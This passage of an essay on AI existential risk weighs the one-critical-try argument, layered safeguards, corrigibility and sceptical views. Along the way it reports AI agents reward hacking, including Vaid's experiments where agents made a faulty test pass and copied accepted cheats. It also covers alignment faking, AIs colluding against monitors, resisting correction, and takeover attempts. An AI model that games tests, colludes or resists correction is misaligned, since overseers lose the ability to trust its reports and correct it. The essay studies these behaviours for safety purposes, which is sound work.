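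NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded as the craft prepared for orbit. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics well, but none of its tests reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space. Yudkowsky grants that the mission would have failed much sooner without testing, but concludes that a new system in new conditions can still fail after such preparation, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its valves.

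The Maginot Line is an example of a failure that allowed no second try. Drawing on the First World War, France began building a hugely expensive chain of forts along its borders in 1929. Its commanders left gaps where they thought the terrain would slow an attacker, and they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French could respond, and France fell. Some of the lessons it had learned were wrong for the new war, and it couldn't go back and extend the forts. One commenter disputed this history, arguing that the line was meant to push the Germans into a single decisive battle in Belgium, and that it worked. Even on that account, France lost the battle and couldn't fight it again.

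Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one chance. The official argues that there will be many clashes with German soldiers, and that France won't be conquered the first time a French soldier is killed. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get only one chance to build the company. Likewise, developers can recover from thousands of errors in individual AI systems and still have no way to recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

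The charge is fair against anyone who thinks that surviving small failures proves we could survive the large one, but it doesn't apply to the more common view that small failures teach people how to avoid the large one. The company's founders may get only one attempt, but they are more likely to succeed if they have already learned from making fifty bad shoes.

### A standard far below perfection

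Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AI that did one hugely important job if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 per cent. He would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. Russell's proposed limit on the risk of losing control is tens of millions of times stricter.

He also writes that anyone who got the risk of extinction below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort. The essay offers little support for this substantial claim. If it is wrong, there may be many ways to build a superintelligence with a 10 or 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, and people would have to decide whether any of them was good enough. Much of the present disagreement is about risks in that range.

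Goertzel's "Scary Idea" described the Institute as requiring a provably safe design. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. Like Goertzel, they doubt that such a proof is possible, since a real machine may not match its mathematical description. For instance, someone could prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't alter a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell. Yudkowsky adds in *Irretrievability* that MIRI's mathematical papers were never an attempt to get everything right by pure theory. One commenter thought he was giving up too much, since cryptographers also rely on assumptions about the real world and their proofs still establish much of a system's security.

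The supplement compares AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to a car with faulty seatbelts whose driver should pull over as a precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares approve of taking justified risks, but they don't consider extinction a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement they co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

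They also deny that alignment is all-or-nothing. In their supplement, they accept that people who knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error and get an excellent result. But they reject the idea that a mostly aligned AI would bring a mostly good future. An AI might act nicely 95 per cent of the time for reasons that stop applying once it has power. A club treasurer who handles 95 per cent of payments honestly can still empty the account with the other 5 per cent. How much small errors in an AI's goals would matter is a separate dispute, but even if they mattered very little, that wouldn't give humanity another attempt.

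Their position therefore combines the no-recovery claim with a very high estimate of the chance of failure, but it doesn't include the zero-failure claim. Evidence that developers could reduce the risk to a few per cent would refute their objection but not Yampolskiy's.

### How much the analogies prove

First attempts in space often succeed. The two Viking landers were NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, and both landed safely. NASA designed them to work for 90 days on the surface, and Viking 1 lasted about 25 times as long. When Mars Observer failed, the loss was final only for that mission, since NASA flew several of the same instruments again on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky acknowledges that humanity can recover from losing a probe.

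A former aerospace engineer in the essay's discussion gave two figures for less experienced builders. Until about 2009, roughly half of all CubeSats, very small satellites that universities often built from off-the-shelf parts, either never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days. The engineer also guessed, much more roughly, that a clever, well-funded team with no sense of what could go wrong would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of landing a probe on its first try. The odds of succeeding in a single attempt evidently vary widely, depending on how hard the task is and how well the builders understand it.

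Yudkowsky replies that good engineers succeed partly by refusing hopeless projects. If someone asked NASA's engineers for a highly contagious virus that safely stopped people ageing, they would say no, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. He thinks biologists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what goes on inside a language model, and he compares AI developers to alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but couldn't explain why. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how little developers will understand when they make their single attempt. Having only one attempt makes ignorance far more dangerous, but it isn't evidence of how ignorant they will be.

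The Maginot Line analogy has a different weakness. Germany also had only one attempt, and it won. As one commenter pointed out, a country at war only has to blunder less than its enemy. Another noted that a single contest brings the odds closer to even, which helps the weaker side. If the stronger side wins 70 per cent of battles, for instance, it would win a best-of-five series about 84 per cent of the time.

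That led someone to ask whether an AI's first attempt at a takeover would be just as likely to go wrong. One answer was that a player who gets only one game of chess against a baby will still probably win. But chess has fixed rules, and the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people respond to one. It might also be only slightly more capable than the people trying to stop it. Others replied that a failed attempt needn't be the AI's last, since it might go unnoticed or leave a copy running elsewhere. The comparison with Germany is therefore somewhat reassuring if the first dangerous AI is only modestly superhuman, but offers very little comfort if it is vastly so.

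One reader, who thought the essay mostly pointed at hard problems, complained that it was "not actually making many hard claims". The essay establishes that a problem can be extremely hard even when people can test, learn and proceed gradually. That is a much weaker conclusion than that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. A defender answered that Yudkowsky has spent about two decades on the question and gives his other reasons elsewhere, and that this essay is only about irretrievability. This is a good defence of the essay, but it means that the case for near-certain catastrophe depends on those other reasons.

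### Whether critics have misread the argument

Yudkowsky thinks much of the opposition comes from people who refuse to understand his claim. He complains that when he says humanity gets one attempt, they take him to mean that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that experiments on earlier AIs are worthless. He thinks they have strong motives to misunderstand him, above all at AI companies, and he calls the worst offenders "disaster monkeys".

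In the discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, collected some earlier remarks by safety researchers as examples. Paul Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Sam Marks had written that talk of a first critical try downplays the importance of trial and error. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the issue was whether people would learn enough, not whether they would learn anything. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her question by saying that she is downplaying how revenue pays rent.

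The text of *AGI Ruin* supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point, since it says plainly that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. But it then gives a long series of reasons why that information may not help with the dangerous ones, so a reader could easily conclude that he considered it nearly worthless. One commenter who reread the text called Christiano's summary a "mild exaggeration" and Marks's accurate.

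The researchers Yudkowsky accuses mostly accept that there will be critical tries. In the *Irretrievability* discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. This work includes studying the weaker AIs, using them to do safety research and strengthening the world's defences. He thought Yudkowsky had never properly addressed the best reasons to expect this work to help, even in the new essay. The misreading is real in places, but clearing it up leaves a large disagreement about how much people can learn in time.

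Some of the confusion comes from the word "one-shot". A commenter asked whether every extinction threat is one-shot, since extinction is always permanent. Others answered that a critical try is one where the attempt itself may prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people can send another if there is time before the asteroid hits. If an attempt to build a safe superintelligence fails, the superintelligence might fight back and prevent another attempt.

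Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined "critical" and "first" separately. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is barely a first try. Deploying a powerful AI is much more of one, he argued, because the AI may be able to tell a test from real use. He compared this to a capsule whose software contains a setting that is always 1 in tests and becomes 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The engineers can't read the code to see what the setting does.

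Kokotajlo put the chance of success at about two in three if there were just one critical try and developers were no more overoptimistic than people usually are. He expects several, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 per cent. After allowing for companies' secrecy, their poor understanding of AI and the pressure to race, he put the chance of failure on current plans at 80 or 90 per cent. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they show that someone can accept the whole argument about critical tries and still think most of the danger comes from the circumstances in which companies make them. He also thought people could change those circumstances. Very realistic tests could make a critical try less unlike what came before, and layers of monitoring and redundancy could make a single failure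 less likely to be catastrophic.

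## The case that imperfect safeguards can be enough

Some researchers take the risk of an AI takeover seriously but deny that safety must be near-perfect. The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk between 1 and 40 per cent, with his own estimate in the lower part of that range. He recommends many measures that each help a little, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow AI down once it starts to speed up its own development. He worries that a campaign for a total halt draws people away from these easier measures, and he suspects that it has already put off one wealthy donor.

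Partial measures can add up. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and five measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk is left, it falls to about 6.6 per cent, even though no single measure comes close to solving the problem. A critic told MacAskill that his easy wins weren't wins, because they wouldn't bring the risk down to a comfortable 0.1 per cent, and probably not even below 50 per cent. MacAskill disputes the 50 per cent forecast. The 0.1 per cent figure is a standard for going ahead, and a measure can be worth taking even if it leaves the risk far above that level.

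"Good enough" can mean that a safeguard is worth having, or that a whole set of safeguards is enough to justify building a superintelligence. MacAskill is mostly defending partial measures in the first sense. He doesn't say that a 6.6 per cent chance of takeover would be acceptable, and he calls the present situation crazy.

The essay *Success without dignity* similarly argues, against Yudkowsky, that humanity has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. It describes the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, where extra effort achieves almost nothing at the bottom and a lot in the middle. It places humanity nearer the middle, which is a reason to work harder. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also accepts that takeover is plausible. It says the book's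 arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10 and 90 per cent.

People who think humanity must avoid even one existential failure may still recommend gradual improvement. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) takes this position and concludes that developers should keep adding "nines" of reliability. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. In practice, adding nines means setting a very strict limit on risk and continuing to tighten it, whereas Yampolskiy thinks only zero risk is acceptable.

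### An AI that helps to correct itself

One reason to hope an imperfect AI might be enough is that it could help fix its own remaining faults. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an AI that helps its makers find out whether they built the right thing, fix their mistakes and stay in control.

Christiano argues that an AI that wants to do what people want doesn't need an exact picture of what that is. It only has to know that they would prefer its picture to get better. Suppose an office assistant has the wrong idea of how her employer likes the files arranged. If she wants to arrange them the way he likes, she will ask, or at least change her system when he complains, but if she wants alphabetical order, she will keep quietly putting the files back. Similarly, an AI that wants to do what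 people want will try to pass on an improved version of its goals when it helps design its successor, whereas an ordinary goal-seeking AI would pass on its own mistake.

He describes this as a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so developers need only get "close enough". If each generation of AI removes a fifth of the error it inherited, about 11 per cent of the original error is left after ten generations. If each generation adds a fifth instead, the error grows about sixfold. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reasons similarly in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He finds it hard to believe that misalignment would stay exactly level while AI helps to build better AI, so he expects it to grow or shrink. He thinks developers can make it shrink with enough investment and without new discoveries,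 but he admits that it could grow instead.

To be in the basin, an AI has to care about what its overseer wants now, including a working off switch. It isn't enough for the AI to accept correction only because it believes it shares the overseer's long-term values. Christiano points out that a slight divergence in those values would turn the two into adversaries. He concedes that an AI that has learned to be corrigible might still fail on unusual inputs, and that some mistakes clearly lead to disaster, but he rejects the view that "any false move leads to disaster".

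*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* turns this idea into a plan. Developers would first train an AI to follow instructions on research projects that take a human expert 12 months, while they can still check its work. They would then ask it to build an AI that can be trusted with 24-month projects, and repeat the process with longer ones. They would not have to start with a system fit to be "god emperor", a test that the post says most humans would fail. A 12-month AI could supervise a more capable one by having many copies of itself grade a single piece of work. It could also test the more capable AI on questions whose answers only the supervisor has, such as forecasts of events that have already happened.

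Commenters objected that this assumes a trustworthy AI at the start. One pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that programs are much easier to check than alignment research. The same commenter recalled a simulated robot hand that human graders rewarded for grasping a ball. It learned to appear to hold the ball, because that was easier and the graders couldn't tell the difference. The reply was that people must align one system themselves, but it need not be much smarter than they are or do more work than they can evaluate. That makes the job smaller, though anyone who can't tell a sound alignment plan from a persuasive one would still fail at it.

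MIRI proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, and now doubts that today's developers can achieve it. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares an AI facing retraining to a person who refuses a pill that would make them enjoy murder, because they object to murder now. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it, so most AIs would have a reason to resist correction. Training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to find ways around obstacles, such as a programmer's guardrails. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for these reasons. It expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one or the other.

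This reply accepts that the basin exists but denies that current training would put an AI inside it. Christiano had argued that getting in is fairly easy, because a machine needs no deep grasp of human values to predict that people want the off button to work, and greater intelligence improves such predictions. But an AI can predict what people want without acting on it. Christiano's argument covers AIs that do act on it, and the disagreement is over whether training produces them.

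*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raises a doubt about repeated fixes that is similar to Yudkowsky's doubt about testing. A shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake will find the leaks that appear there, but has to calculate what ten years of ocean waves and salt will do. AI developers lack the theory for such calculations, and even an AI willing to help would mostly be guessing. The essay accepts that each fix improves the odds, but predicts that the gains will run out quickly and that the method will almost certainly fail. That estimate comes from imagining faults that would pass every test, and the essay itself warns that a creative person can imagine too many such faults.

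Some researchers would try to remove the conflict between corrigibility and other goals by making corrigibility the only goal. Potham (2025) describes an AI whose sole objective is to empower a chosen human to guide and correct it. Max Harms worked out much of the theory, but essentially no experiments have followed, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms. People have argued since 2017 about how wide the basin is and whether ordinary training lands inside it, but they have hardly measured either.

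### Assuming that something will break

Defence in depth doesn't require a cooperative AI. Safety researchers often compare it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, some outside the model, such as controls on training data. Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, expects AI safety to resemble computer security, which no single brilliant idea has solved.

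Nuclear engineers use a strict version of the idea, called the single-failure criterion, which requires a reactor's emergency systems to work even if any one component fails. A plant with only one cooling pump doesn't meet it, however reliable that pump is, and needs a second pump with its own power supply. The American rule also counts several breakdowns caused by one event as a single failure, so two pumps that would both stop if the same cable burned don't meet it either.

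This standard is very demanding, but it is nearly the opposite of the zero-failure claim, because it is based on the assumption that parts will break and covers what happens next.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers break the rule. Its software could automatically push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two sensors for that angle, but the software used only one at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading made the software push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

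Boeing had counted on the pilots as another safeguard, but before the first crash its manuals didn't tell them about the software. The same bad sensor that activated the dangerous software also set off confusing cockpit warnings, which made the pilots a less reliable backup. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors.

A common-cause failure like this can undermine defence in depth because the safeguards no longer fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous failures and are independent, all three will miss the same one only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

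If there is also a 5 per cent chance that some common cause defeats all three safeguards, the chance of a miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth independent safeguard of the same quality would lower that only to 5.01 per cent if the common cause defeats it as well. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6 per cent, so once a system has a few layers, the useful work is mostly in finding weaknesses they share.

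Fukushima is the standard example. In 2011 the plant had more than a dozen backup diesel generators, but one tsunami cut off nearly all the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

Layers can also help defenders when an attack takes many steps. Barak contrasts a model that refuses dangerous requests, which an attacker has to fool only once, with a monitor for suspicious activity, which the attacker has to evade every time. A monitor that detects just 10 per cent of bad requests would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing all 50 in a series. This is Yampolskiy's argument about accumulating risk, with the risk falling on the attacker. It also assumes independence, and a monitor that misses a disguised request once may miss the same disguise 50 times. Someone must also be able to stop the attack once the monitor detects it.

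Barak doesn't think any of this will happen by itself. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall a hundredfold. He expects AI developers to have far less time and a much wider range of accidents to prevent.

### What AI safeguards share

Researchers have only begun to study whether AI safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of building safer AI with seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a sudden jump in capability, an AI pretending early in training to be aligned, AIs colluding with one another, good behaviour in training not carrying over to new situations, and developers refusing to accept a method's expense or loss of performance.

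Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train language models. In one, people rate the model's answers. In another, an AI rates them using written principles. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalisation, developers use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model and hope the model will learn more than the supervisor can teach. Dung and Mai judge that the last two are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions. Human ratings are vulnerable to five of those six. The exception is collusion, because the ratings don't come from an AI. Any of the five shared conditions could therefore make all three methods fail together, so combining them adds less protection than combining methods with different weaknesses.

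They found AI debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's lies. This might catch a deceptive AI, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. It doesn't depend on a judge, but an AI that learned early to deceive might fool it. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, though both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over. Nobody had yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general model.

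Dung and Mai call these yes-or-no judgements exploratory. Two methods that share a weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time, and the analysis gives no probabilities. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which may well fail for other reasons. But it makes a good case against counting today's standard training methods as three separate layers.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the existing ones. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10 per cent of failures. Adding one that misses only 5 per cent, all of them among the failures the first also misses, leaves 5 per cent uncaught. Adding one that misses 30 per cent, but independently of the first, leaves 3 per cent uncaught.

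Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's survival. Each of their four layers is a way people might survive. AI may hit a technical barrier before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people may ban the research that would make it that powerful. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals may lead it to leave people alone, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail.

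If each of the four stories has an even chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. The condition about earlier failures matters because a single cause can make several safeguards fail together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an all-out race between countries to build superintelligence. The ban, the attempt to give AI safe goals and the effort to detect hostile systems each fail 80 per cent of the time in a race and 20 per cent of the time without one. Each still fails half the time on average, but all three fail together 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 12.5 per cent expected if their failures were independent. With an even chance of a technical barrier, the total risk rises from 6.25 to 13 per cent.

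Barak's own proposals depend heavily on AI systems watching one another. He thinks current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may misunderstand a task or pursue it by improper means, but they don't secretly work toward some unrelated goal. If so, a model that does a task and one that checks its work have no shared plan to protect, and developers can catch more failures by adding checks. He accepts that more capable systems could begin to scheme, in which case extra monitors would be useless if they colluded.

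Barak also argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today stronger countries contain it. He thinks aligned AIs could similarly contain a hostile one if they had far more computing power. One commenter replied that AIs are much more alike than people are, so if developers fail to align them, many could turn out misaligned for the same reason. Another expected different companies' systems to differ. A third worried that AI would produce many lethal technologies within a few years, and that defenders would have to counter every one in time. Barak answered that he was only denying that attackers have an unlimited advantage, not promising safety.

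### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how similar AI agents' failures are. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't do the task was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

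The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

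These rates matter greatly for any safeguard that relies on several agents. If four agents each cheated 7 per cent of the time and decided independently, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If instead one agent cheats 7 per cent of the time and the other three each copy it 94 per cent of the time, all four cheat about 6 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different experiments.

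In one experiment, cheating spread even though code review caught nearly all of it. The reviewer, another gpt-5.6-luna agent, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which supports Barak's view that a model can check its own kind. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

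Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No code was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent.

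Warnings worked better when they came before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of warned agents cheated when the label was absent, compared with 82 per cent when it was present. With no label and one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. An honest agent is therefore a useful safeguard, but an automatic check that wrongly accepts cheating can largely cancel its effect.

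The cheating didn't always spread. When the networks started a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent versus 32 per cent), but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Every task was a programming problem with one broken test. Cheating to pass such a test is very different from trying to seize power, and is the kind of failure Barak calls bounded.

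Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that the grader let it redefine a theorem's symbols, which could make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

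Using different models might make agents' failures more independent. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A developer would have to test whether a particular mix of models is safer for a particular job.

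## The case that the danger and its urgency are overstated

Advocates of layered safeguards still regard an AI takeover as a serious possibility. Other critics think the people who warn of extinction exaggerate the danger, or at least its urgency. Some of these critics expect AI to stay controllable however capable it becomes. Others make no forecast but object to the quality of the arguments, or to the way the industry uses them. Fast progress in AI has weakened some of these objections but hardly affected others.

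### Capability without power

The most developed sceptical position is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades and with people still in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that capability brings power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A brilliant accountant who can't sign cheques can't empty the company's account, whatever her intentions. For people to lose control, a capable system must first gain a great deal of power and then use it against them. Most alignment research tries to prevent the second step, while Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent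 the first. They would give each AI system only the access its task requires, keep its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They also expect slow adoption to give people time. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been flagging cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Mistakes like this make organisations cautious about relying on AI where errors could do serious harm. Even without such worries, people take a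 long time to reorganise their work. American factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it in at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

On this view, a badly misaligned system would never gain enough power to be dangerous. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The obvious counterexample is an AI that behaves well until it has enough power, like Yudkowsky's patient thief. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can look inside a model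 and use other AI systems to help catch deception. These methods may be enough, but Narayanan and Kapoor give little evidence that they would work on a system much better at deceiving than today's.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow adoption and control without alignment. I think the best reply is that AI's developers adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide places the risks in deploying AI rather than developing it, but a company that develops AI also uses it, and doesn't have to persuade a hospital committee or rebuild a factory to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Slow adoption elsewhere would be little protection against a system that got out of control at its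 developer. Restricting access would still help there, but everyone's safety would then depend on a handful of companies doing it well.

A simpler argument for control is that people will have many chances to stop. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People would have to build a superintelligence, give it control over the resources it runs on, automate the economy and give it access to weapons, and they could refuse at each step. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing, because a superintelligence could earn money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous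 system in advance and cooperate to stop it. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company paused.

This reply is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor than against Pinker, because it counts persuasion and planning among a superintelligence's abilities and so assumes much of the power from the start. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly objects to their definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. An economist can understand a market without being able to direct it. The review adds that markets, societies and ecosystems are too unpredictable for any planner to control, however clever. That is probably true, but a superintelligence may not need that much control to overpower people, just as an army can invade a country without being able to predict its economy.

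### Safety by trial and error

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, expects AI to become safe the way jet airliners did. He argues that nobody could have made jet airliners safe before the jet engine existed, and that engineers then made them safe without any special recipe, by building them, learning how they failed, and refining them for decades.

Aviation worked like this. In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. This revealed a fatigue problem that the designers of later airliners knew to avoid.

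Fixing problems as they arise works only if people survive each failure and have enough time to learn from it before a worse one arrives. Yudkowsky denies that people would survive the failure that matters. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) questions whether there will be enough time. He agrees that the method has worked for thousands of inventions, and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But it assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can badly misjudge a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

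Nielsen also describes a danger that exists even if AI is obedient. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, largely because its members weren't good enough at making and spreading their weapons. An obedient superintelligence could have helped them. Nielsen worries that there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity, and that AI will find it. Nobody knows of one yet, so this part of the risk depends on whether such a technology is possible as well as on how people build AI.

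Narayanan and Kapoor would meet such threats with what they call resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Screening orders for biological ingredients and restricting dangerous materials would hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from an AI or a library. Nielsen considers this kind of reply the best one sceptics have, but again doubts that institutions would act quickly enough.

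The alternative is nonproliferation, keeping powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be nearly impossible to enforce, since many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. It would also leave more of the economy exposed to a single flaw, because more of it would rely on the same few models. They admit that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for most policies, but an open release can't be reversed, because nobody can recall all the copies of a model's weights.

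### Whether an AI would seek power

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case that AI will seek power, like many estimates of existential risk, is weaker than its supporters suggest. That case usually starts from the point Muehlhauser made to Goertzel, that resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal. Money is also useful for almost any goal, but most people don't rob banks to get it. Similarly, the usefulness of resources and self-protection doesn't show that an AI will pursue them, and still less that it will do so until people have no resources left.

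Mathematical versions of the argument often rely on counting outcomes. Imagine an AI that can let people switch it off or stay on and reach any of ten other outcomes. If it is equally likely to favour any of the eleven, the chance that it prefers to stay on is ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. The calculation is correct, but Goertzel's objection to random minds applies here too, since developers train an AI to accept being switched off. And an AI that prefers to stay on might do nothing worse than ignore the off switch.

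The best reply is based on how AI systems are trained, not on a random draw. MIRI argues that training on hard problems teaches an AI to get around obstacles, which is a reason to expect the bias to run in the dangerous direction. Researchers can test this claim on real systems, at least those weak enough to study. Thorstad's objection is a good one against the view that the general argument settles the matter. It is a much weaker reason to think that trained systems won't seek power, and it doesn't affect Nielsen's worry about people who want to misuse an obedient system.

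### Who gains from talk of extinction

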